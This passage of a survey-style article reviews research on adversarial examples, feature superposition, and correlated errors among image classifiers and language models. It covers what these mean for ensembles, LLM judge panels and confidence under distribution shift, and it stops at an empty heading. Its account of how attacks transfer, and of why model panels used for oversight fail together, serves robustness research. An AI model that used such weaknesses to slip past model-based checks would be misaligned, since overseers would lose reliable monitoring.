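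Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with different random starting weights. They counted an alteration as a "bug" if it fooled the first network but barely changed the average output of the other four. The proportion of bugs depended on how much the adversary could change. When no pixel could move by more than 3 steps on a scale of 255, about 40% of the successful adversarial examples were bugs by their loosest cutoff. At 8 steps, only 0.2% were. So when the limit was 8 steps, a standard attack on one network almost always affected the others, even though it was not designed to.

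The bugs were also fragile under small random rotations, crops and colour changes. After these changes, the attacked network returned to the original label about 86% of the time on adversarial examples built not to transfer, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. But all the networks in these comparisons had the same design and training data, so the figures may overstate how much very different networks share.

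### Interference between features

The non-robust account concerns what networks learn, but not how they store it. In a network that uses superposition, as TaxiGPT does, each feature is a direction in a layer's space of activations, and there are too many features for all the directions to be at right angles. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. If a_i is the activity of feature i, and v_i is its direction, with a length of 1, the network's reading of feature j is

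a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

Interference is the sum of what other features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. Suppose a layer with 400 dimensions stores 401 features: 400 at right angles to one another and a "cat" feature that overlaps with each of them by 0.05. An ordinary photograph activates only a few of the 400, so they add little to the "cat" reading. If an adversary gives each of the 400 an activity of 0.05, the reading rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, though the photograph contains nothing like a cat. If the signs of those activities were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the reading would typically change by only 0.05.

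Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the amount of superposition. Networks that stored features in opposite pairs were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so vulnerability depends on how features overlap as well as how many are stored.

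Their evidence from a larger network, ResNet18, is indirect because nobody can measure or change its superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into a few features at a time. Autoencoders of the same size reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less overlap. In the last group of layers, the stronger of two attacks raised the number of active features per image from about 126 to 351. This is what the account predicts, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability comes from interference.

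### When the interference is predictable

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, examined a task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most. A linear network has to squeeze this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. To move the network's answer from class j to class k as cheaply as possible, an adversary should change the evidence for every class i in proportion to

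v_i · (v_k − v_j)

where v_i is now the direction that represents class i. Evidence for unrelated classes changes too, because their directions overlap with the difference between j and k.

A standard attack that did not use this formula found nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between its changes and the formula's was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. This is not very surprising in a linear network, since such attacks follow the slope of the network's error, which here points in almost the same direction as the formula's changes.

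In an uncompressed network, where the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered which class had the most evidence, so the new answer was correct.

They then tested transfer between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In one group's training data, the evidence for each class varied independently. Seven classes can be arranged in two dimensions in many ways that work, and each network learned its own arrangement. Only 5% of attacks transferred. In another group's data, the evidence came in pairs that tended to appear together, which restricted the possible arrangements, and 33% of attacks transferred. In the last group's data, each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order. These networks learned nearly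 the same arrangement, apart from rotations that don't change the best attack, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Suppose the directions for "horse" and "cat" are close together in one network, so a little extra evidence for "horse" also raises the score of "cat". In another network, the two directions may be opposite, and the same change lowers the score of "cat". An adversarial example made of many such changes for the first network works on the second only if most of the overlaps between directions have the same sign in both networks.

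The results for image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last step of vision transformers and checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Strong regularisation, which limits the size of the weights, raised the correlation in networks without the narrow layer because it led them to use fewer dimensions. In an ordinary classifier with enough dimensions for its classes, overlap at the last step explains little about an attack's effects, though interference in earlier layers might still matter. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

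### Why separate models fall to the same input

According to Ilyas and colleagues, separate models fail on the same adversarial input because they learn the same fragile features from similar data. Another explanation, based on superposition, is that the models' features overlap in the same way.

The features a network uses may not be enough to explain which attacks succeed against it. Almost no attacks transferred between Stevinson and colleagues' independent-evidence networks, even though all of them used the same evidence and were more than 95% accurate on the same task. On this account, a feature's fragility also depends on how the network stores it, so the same feature may be safe in a network that keeps it at right angles to the others.

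The relabelling experiment is harder to explain by superposition. If an attack exploited only accidental overlaps in one network, a new network should learn nothing about real dogs and frogs from the attack's alterations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain combinations of features that are useful in their own right and happen to interfere, but they did not test this.

The two accounts may describe different stages of one process. Correlations in the training data influence both which features a network learns and how it arranges them. The vision transformers developed similar overlaps between classes, such as "cat" and "dog", even when they started from different weights. Networks trained on the same data could therefore learn the same features and arrange them similarly, so that an attack on one also works on another.

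*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) connects the accounts more directly. It used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, whereas networks trained normally kept all 100 features at two of those levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained networks needed less superposition.

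However, the design makes this outcome fairly likely. Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones, so leaving out a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as leaving out a strong one. The networks also only reconstructed their inputs, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is faint, not that it predicts a label but is easy to reverse. The study shows how losing non-robust features could reduce superposition, but not that this happens in image classifiers.

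Neither account requires two networks to have similar internal representations. For an input to fool both, they only have to respond to it in similar ways, whatever the reason. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. A change to the input affects both equally, but a change to one network's internal activations usually does not have the same effect when applied to the other's.

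Models can respond alike for several reasons. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between the detectors depended more on a shared basic architecture with one kind of attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data with another.

Adversarial training can also make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar parts of an image even if their architectures differ, and that attacks transfer better between two such classifiers than between other pairs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that adversarially trained models focus on the same meaningful parts of objects. This has a simple explanation in the vote model. If adversarial training removes the fragile features, each model is harder to fool, but the models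 have fewer features left to differ in. This matters for anyone who hopes to protect a system with an ensemble of such models.

### From deliberate shifts to natural ones

Adversarial examples show that a small change can make thousands of weak heuristics fail together, and that an adversary can find such a change with little computation. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because the adversary chooses the direction of the change to make that particular model fail.

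The model with 10,000 weak features shows how much depends on that choice. Let every feature shift by 0.06 as before, but let only some of the shifts go against the label while the rest go toward it:

| Share of features shifted against the label | Average of the weak features is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 96.4% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

If each feature shifted in its own random direction, the share shifting against the label would almost always be between 48.5% and 51.5%. A share of 75% would be 50 standard deviations from the mean, which will never happen by chance. Independent random shifts therefore cannot reproduce the effect of an adversary, however many features they change.

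A single cause can push many features the wrong way together, as in the example of the portable X-ray machine. It does not have to affect every feature this way, since the vote is no better than a coin flip once three quarters of them go the wrong way. Whether a natural shift goes that far depends on how its effects line up with the features a network has learned, and an attack designed around those features cannot show how a natural shift would affect them. ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, confirms that natural images can fool networks too, but the photographs were chosen for being difficult, so they do not show how common such images are.

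## Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, but most inputs are not adversarial. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how often its members are wrong on the same ordinary or shifted inputs.

Language models, even those from different companies, make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. It is less clear how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions. Few studies have measured how distribution shift affects it.

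### Measuring shared error

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their right-or-wrong records match on 82%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, subtract this expected overlap. Their measure, error consistency, is

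κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of inputs on which the two records match, and c_exp is the share we would expect from the accuracies alone. If the records match on 91% of inputs instead of 82%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of inputs instead of 1%.

Other studies report the phi coefficient, another name for the error correlation. It equals κ when the two models are equally accurate, and otherwise κ is closer to zero.

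Neither measure distinguishes between different wrong answers. If one model calls a cow a camel and another calls it a dog, both measures count the two as agreeing, although split errors harm a vote much less than identical ones. Some researchers therefore count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that has the same form as κ but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Its observed overlap is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

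Two models sometimes make the same mistake by chance, so any count of shared mistakes needs a baseline. If both models answer a four-option question wrongly and their errors are random, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time. But one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so a rate above a third may be due to the question rather than to any similarity between the models.

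### Image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image networks with human observers on three kinds of unusual image: line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In all three experiments, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. The most similar pair on the line drawings, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, had an error consistency of 0.793, although one has 121 layers and the other 18.

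On the drawings and the mixed-texture images, the error consistency between people and networks was close to zero. If the networks had failed only on images that are hard for everyone, people would have tended to fail on the same ones, so these images were hard in a way peculiar to the networks. People and networks shared more errors on the silhouettes.

ImageNet-A uses natural photographs to test for weaknesses that models share. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and deleted those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. They then limited the number of examples of each common confusion, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

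ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. DenseNet-121 was not used to select them, but it classified only about 2% correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal photographs in the same classes right, and the researchers estimated that people would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. If DenseNet-121's errors had been independent of ResNet-50's, its accuracy would have stayed near 90% after the filtering. But the researchers chose these photographs for their difficulty, so the 2% does not show how often the two networks fail together in general. Many of the errors reflected the background. For instance, networks labeled photographs as hummingbirds when they showed only a hummingbird feeder, and associated snow with shovels.

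### One hundred copies of BERT

Models that make the same errors on familiar data can make different ones after a distribution shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one pretrained copy of BERT, an early language model, and ran 100 separate training runs from it, each teaching the model to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

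On new examples like those in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 missed the same 526 of the 9,815 examples. If their errors had been independent at this accuracy, there would have been no example that all 100 missed.

The shifted test, called HANS, contains examples that simple rules get wrong. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swapped sentences like these, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

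The copies seem to have formed two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one that used grammar and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. According to earlier work it cites, the groups also occupy separate regions of weight space, each with low training error.

Despite this variety, a majority vote of the copies would probably have failed on much of the HANS category that includes the swapped sentences, where the best copy was right only 55% of the time and the worst 5%. On the other five categories, the copies were fairly consistent with one another.

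### Language models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors. It uses published answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

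Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Li and Hai gave 28 models 1,557 cases to approve or reject. The cases were factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs, and answers that were either true or common misconceptions. Each model judged every case four times. With their method discussed earlier, they estimated the average latent correlation among open-weight models from different families. It was about 0.58 on cases that should have been approved and 0.60 on cases that should have been rejected.

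A latent correlation of 0.6 has to be converted to an error correlation before we can compare it with other studies. For models that are right 80% of the time, the error correlation is about 0.37. Correlations also vary widely between pairs of models. Under the Gaussian model, if each model is right 80% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of them would make 21% as many errors as a single model at the low end of the middle 90% of correlations, and 90% as many at the high end.

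Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. The median latent correlation between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three such answers was hardly better than one answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of 30 agents running the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent. Different models also tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values.

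Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models from 21 providers missed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. The average error correlation was 0.53, and the average latent correlation was 0.78. The Gaussian model predicts that all 67 will fail on 2.1% of problems when it uses the latent correlation, but only 0.16% when it uses the error correlation.

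Seventeen problems are a small sample, and Chen puts the true rate between 3% and 8%. On graduate-level science questions, the rate at which every model failed rose to 12.7% when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. With multiple choice, at least one model in a large group will often pick the right option by luck.

### What panels gain from voting

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how these correlations affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from MNLI, the dataset that McCoy and colleagues had used for training. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as the right answer.

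The average error correlation between judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones by the formula for effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the vote more accurate.

Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by dividing the items into three levels of difficulty and simulating each judge's votes separately, based on that judge's own record of mistakes at each level. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. Two more datasets of sentence pairs and a test of choosing the better of two responses gave similar results. The table's last row comes from a test of Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026).

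| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | About 98% |

The 98% figure is calculated as if the 15 models were independent voters, each with the group's average accuracy of 74.6%. The actual vote was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model. It was less accurate than the best model because the models' errors overlapped too much for voting to make up for the weaker ones. On 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

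Manrique and colleagues also report that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They do not compare this with chance, which is not necessarily a third even though there were three wrong options. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, that share is 100% on any question that only one model missed. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs.

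In Kohli's main experiment, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on about 99.98%. All nine were also wrong on another 22 pairs, but split between the two wrong labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

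### Hard questions and wrong labels

Models that have nothing else in common can share errors because of the question itself. If the answer key is wrong, all the models that give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On 160 of them, all 37 models were wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong, but in six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Most of the 160 had a correct key, so bad questions do not explain most of these shared errors.

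McCoy and colleagues also suspected that some of the 526 examples that every copy of BERT got wrong were mislabeled. In the legal test, all 15 models missed the same five questions. One was about a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. The right answers to the other two were "both" and "none", but models tended to choose a concrete option.

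Kohli used disagreement among the 100 human labels to control for difficulty. On the main dataset, three difficulty levels explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, and ten levels explained 13.5%. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Human voters' errors appear to be much less correlated than the models'. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn at random from the 100 would be equivalent to 5.79 independent voters on the main dataset. This implies an error correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the models. The comparison favors people because their own majority defines the right answer, but ambiguity that affects people and models equally would not produce such a large difference.

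Human disagreement measures what people find hard, so controlling for it does not remove difficulty that only models have. That difficulty should remain, because it is the shared weakness the researchers want to measure. Most of the other studies have weaker controls. Kim et al. and Goel et al. account for the models' accuracy, but they calculate chance levels as if all wrong options were equally tempting. Li and Hai separate cases that deserve approval from those that do not, but they do not adjust for how hard each case is.

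### Shared data and similar features

Separately trained models often learn from much of the same text, which could give them the same misconceptions. None of these language-model studies tested this by changing only the training data. They compared models from the same family or company with models from different ones. This is a rough substitute because related models share architecture and training methods as well as data.

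The comparisons give a small and uneven effect:

- On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6 points, other things being equal.
- Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603.
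- Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on cases that deserved rejection, once they had adjusted for the models' capability and the task.

Most of the shared error therefore does not depend on the models being from the same family. This does not establish how much of the error comes from data that all the families use.

Models might also make the same mistakes because they have learned similar features. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether errors are less correlated inside the models than in their answers. They gave 15 open-weight models true and false claims and trained a linear probe for each model, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

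On false claims, the probes' errors had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers. The overlap does not seem to arise only when a model turns its internal state into words. Similar representations of the claims could explain this overlap, but so could misleading claims. Training the probes on labelled claims may also have given them some errors in common.

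Gorbett and colleagues also show why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A less accurate partner can cancel most of the benefit of a lower correlation. For example, if two models are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the new partner is wrong 25% of the time, joint errors fall only to 9.5%.

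### Predicting which models will fail together

Similarities in how models write may predict which of them will fail together better than the company name does. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with file compression, since texts that share phrases or structures take less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then repeated the comparison with the characters of each text shuffled, and removed the part of the similarity that this predicted. The remaining similarity reflects how the models order and structure their text.

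They then tested whether this measure predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and common misconceptions. On all ten, pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers, after adjustment for capability and for how much their answers differed in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so the measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in shared wrong answers between pairs. With two better measures of meaning, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and −0.11.

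Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. Two models may give different opinions and still make the same mistakes.

The study controls for tempting wrong answers by basing each pair's expected agreement on how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to a question. A question that draws every model to one wrong option therefore raises both expected and observed agreement. But this control also removes the effect of any weakness that all 38 models share, so the result shows which pairs are more alike than the rest but gives little information about how much the whole group has in common.

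Tieman and Markou also used the measure to choose groups of five models. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar capability chosen at random. This is a useful but modest reduction in errors of about 10%.

### Do better models share more errors?

More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, chose the same wrong answer more often, by about 13 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and about 5 on the larger one. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of about 0.44, up from 0.39.

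This could mean that better models are becoming more alike, for example because their developers use the same data and methods. It could also happen without the models becoming more alike, because accurate models miss fewer ordinary questions, so flawed and misleading questions make up a larger share of their errors.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a test has four options per question, and 4% of its questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. Each model independently chooses the true answer with some fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the other three at random.

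| Chance of choosing the true answer | Same wrong answer when both count as wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.03 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.42 |

The better models appear to share most of their errors because they give the correct answers to questions whose answer key is wrong. Adjusting for overall accuracy does not remove this effect, because the error correlation already accounts for accuracy. Researchers could test this explanation by checking the answer key for every question that most of the best models miss, then measuring the correlation again.

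On the legal test, Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option and found that the strongest ones clustered together, regardless of company. But two models that are both right about 90% of the time must agree on most questions, so the grouping does not show whether strong models also share more of their mistakes.

### Does a shift make errors more alike?

Most panel studies use fixed benchmarks and don't test distribution shift. Li and Hai estimated correlations on half of their items and predicted the panels' losses well on the other half, but both halves came from the same four benchmarks. Tieman and Markou predicted errors on tasks unlike the prompts they started from. Their result shows that similarity between two models carries over from one task to another, but not whether the models' errors become more or less alike when the data change. To test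 that, researchers would have to give the same models each question in both its original and a shifted form.

The evidence from older classifiers is mixed. The image networks made very similar errors on line drawings, while the copies of BERT, which had agreed on almost everything, disagreed on swapped sentences. Differences in training data cannot explain this contrast, because the models within each experiment learned the task from the same examples. BERT's training data may have been consistent with two rules, one based on grammar and one on shared words, with small chance differences in training determining which rule each copy learned. The image networks may all have learned similar features.

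The passage of time is one shift that affects all language models. One of the legal questions was about a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court, and only one of the 15 models got it right. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data. Using a panel of models from different companies gives little protection against a change in the law that is too recent for all of their training data.

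Error correlation alone could miss the complete failure of a panel of models. If every model is wrong on every shifted question, their error records don't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

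## Why are shared failures confident, and does disagreement give warning?

A classifier's confidence grows with the lead of the winning answer, so when many heuristics support the same wrong answer, the classifier tends to be wrong with high confidence.

Suppose a photograph shows either a cow or a camel, and both are equally likely beforehand. Ten cues each point to the right animal 70% of the time, and all ten point to "cow". If the cues are independent given the animal, each one multiplies the odds of "cow" by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Together they give odds of about 4,784 to 1, which justify 99.98% confidence. If the ten cues are copies of one cue, they justify only 70%. A classifier that still multiplies the odds ten times will report 99.98% because it counts the same evidence ten times, as if ten forecasters who relied on the same news story were independent.

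Training normally prevents this kind of double counting on familiar data, because the training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A single 70% cue should get a weight of about 0.85 on the log-odds scale. If ten such cues always agree in training, their weights will sum to about 0.85, and the classifier will output 70%.

The weights therefore fit the correlations in the training data and stay the same when those correlations change. If the ten copies became independent, the classifier's confidence would still be 70% when all ten agreed, which is too low. A classifier trained on ten independent cues that later became copies would be 99.98% confident and wrong 30% of the time.

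### What happens when the correlation rises

A less extreme change can also do a lot of damage. Suppose a classifier uses 100 cues to choose between two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each cue is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2y and a variance of 1, so its sign is right 58% of the time. In training, the cues are independent given the label. A cue with value x then adds 0.4x to the log-odds of +1, so a calibrated classifier's log-odds are 0.4 times the sum of the cues. The sum has a mean of 20y and a standard deviation of 10, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

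Now suppose that a disturbance, such as unstable lighting, pushes all the cues up or down together. Each cue keeps its mean and variance, but all 100 now share a fifth of that variance, so the latent correlation is 0.2. The variance of the sum rises from 100 to 100 + 9,900 × 0.2 = 2,080, and its standard deviation rises from 10 to about 46. The mean is still 20y.

| | Independent cues | Latent correlation of 0.2 |
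|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one cue | 58% | 58% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 97.7% | 67% |
| Average confidence | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Inputs with over 99% confidence | 80% | 82% |
| Error rate among those inputs | 0.1% | 30% |

The vote loses 31 percentage points of accuracy, but average confidence hardly changes, so a developer who monitored only confidence would see little sign of the drop. The shared disturbance often pushes the sum far from zero, and the classifier treats a large sum as strong evidence whether it is positive or negative.

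Dividing the log-odds by 20.8, a correction called temperature scaling, would make the classifier calibrated again. For example, log-odds of 8 give a confidence of 99.97%, which the correction would lower to about 60%. The correction would not change which answer wins, so the vote would still be right only 67% of the time. A developer would need labelled examples from after the shift to find the right divisor.

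### Confidence far from the training data

A network can also become more confident just because an input is extreme. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow linearly with the multiplier, so confidence approaches 100%.

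This happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, because if we halve all the scores, the input only has to go about twice as far to reach the same confidence. In the vote model, the votes keep getting larger even though the heuristics behind them have not become more reliable.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on pictures of house numbers, 74% on classrooms and 83% on random noise. None of the unfamiliar images belonged to its ten classes, so ideally it would have given each class a probability of 10%.

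They then trained a network to spread its probability evenly on noise images, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and its accuracy on ordinary test images did not drop. But on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other kinds of objects, average confidence was 76% with or without the extra training. Noise is a poor substitute for unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data, which are the ones most likely to contain cues the network has learned.

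Not every classifier is highly confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, in which each vote weakens as the input moves away from a training example, assigns almost equal probability to every class on distant inputs. They left open how to get the same guarantee for ordinary neural networks.

### Overconfidence in an average

Averaging can fail to dilute one model's excess confidence, because a more confident model has larger scores and so more influence on the average. In the earlier example of a brown dog on grass, two models each gave 0.4 to "dog". One gave 0.6 to "cow" and the other gave 0.6 to "camel", so "dog" won on average. If we triple the first model's scores, its own answer is still "cow", but the averages become 0.8 for "dog", 0.9 for "cow" and 0.3 for "camel", so its mistake becomes the combined answer.

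Lin and colleagues found this problem in WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of two models instead of their outputs. One is the pre-trained image model CLIP, and the other is a copy fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet. On the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned copy was right only 37% of the time, although its average confidence was above 70%. The original CLIP was well calibrated. In Lin and colleagues' mathematical model of broken links, with p = 0.9, the averaged model loses more than 3.4 percentage points of accuracy once one model's scores are over five times as large as the other's.

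Their fix, balanced averaging (BANG), uses two training techniques to make the fine-tuned copy less confident before averaging. Label smoothing lowers the right class's share of the label from 100% to, say, 80% and divides the rest among the other classes. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted datasets |
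|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned copy | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

BANG is 1.9 percentage points more accurate than WiSE-FT on the shifted datasets. Some of this gain could come from a better fine-tuned model, since the two techniques raised that model's accuracy on those datasets from 53.8% to 56.6%. To check, Lin and colleagues took the original fine-tuned model and only scaled down its weights before averaging. This was nearly as accurate as BANG, so most of the gain seems to come from balancing the two models' influence.

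When an ensemble averages outputs, a developer can calibrate each member first. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) did this with pairs of models, each containing a standard model and a "robust" model trained using a method intended to work better after a shift. They used temperature scaling on familiar data to match each model's average confidence to its accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities.

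On 11 natural shifts, such as photographs from new places or in new styles, the average was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. Across all 14 datasets in the study, calibrating the models before averaging them gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% without calibration. Choosing the two models' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data gave only 72.1%, as we would expect if this favoured the model that relied on spurious features.

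The other three datasets reversed a spurious feature, for example by putting land birds on water. Going by the averages that Kumar and colleagues report, the calibrated pair was right about 75% of the time on these, compared with 83% for the robust model and 61% for the standard one. They explain the difference with a simple model. If a spurious feature is missing after a shift, the standard model contributes little and the robust model determines the pair's answer. If the feature is reversed, the standard model pushes the pair toward the wrong answer.

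Calibrating on familiar data did not make the models' confidence reliable after the shift. The standard model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 1.6% on familiar data and 11.3% on shifted data. Sometimes the standard model was more confident than the robust one but less accurate. Calibration improved the models' averaged predictions by making each model's influence more equal, but the resulting probabilities were still unreliable.

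### What disagreement can measure

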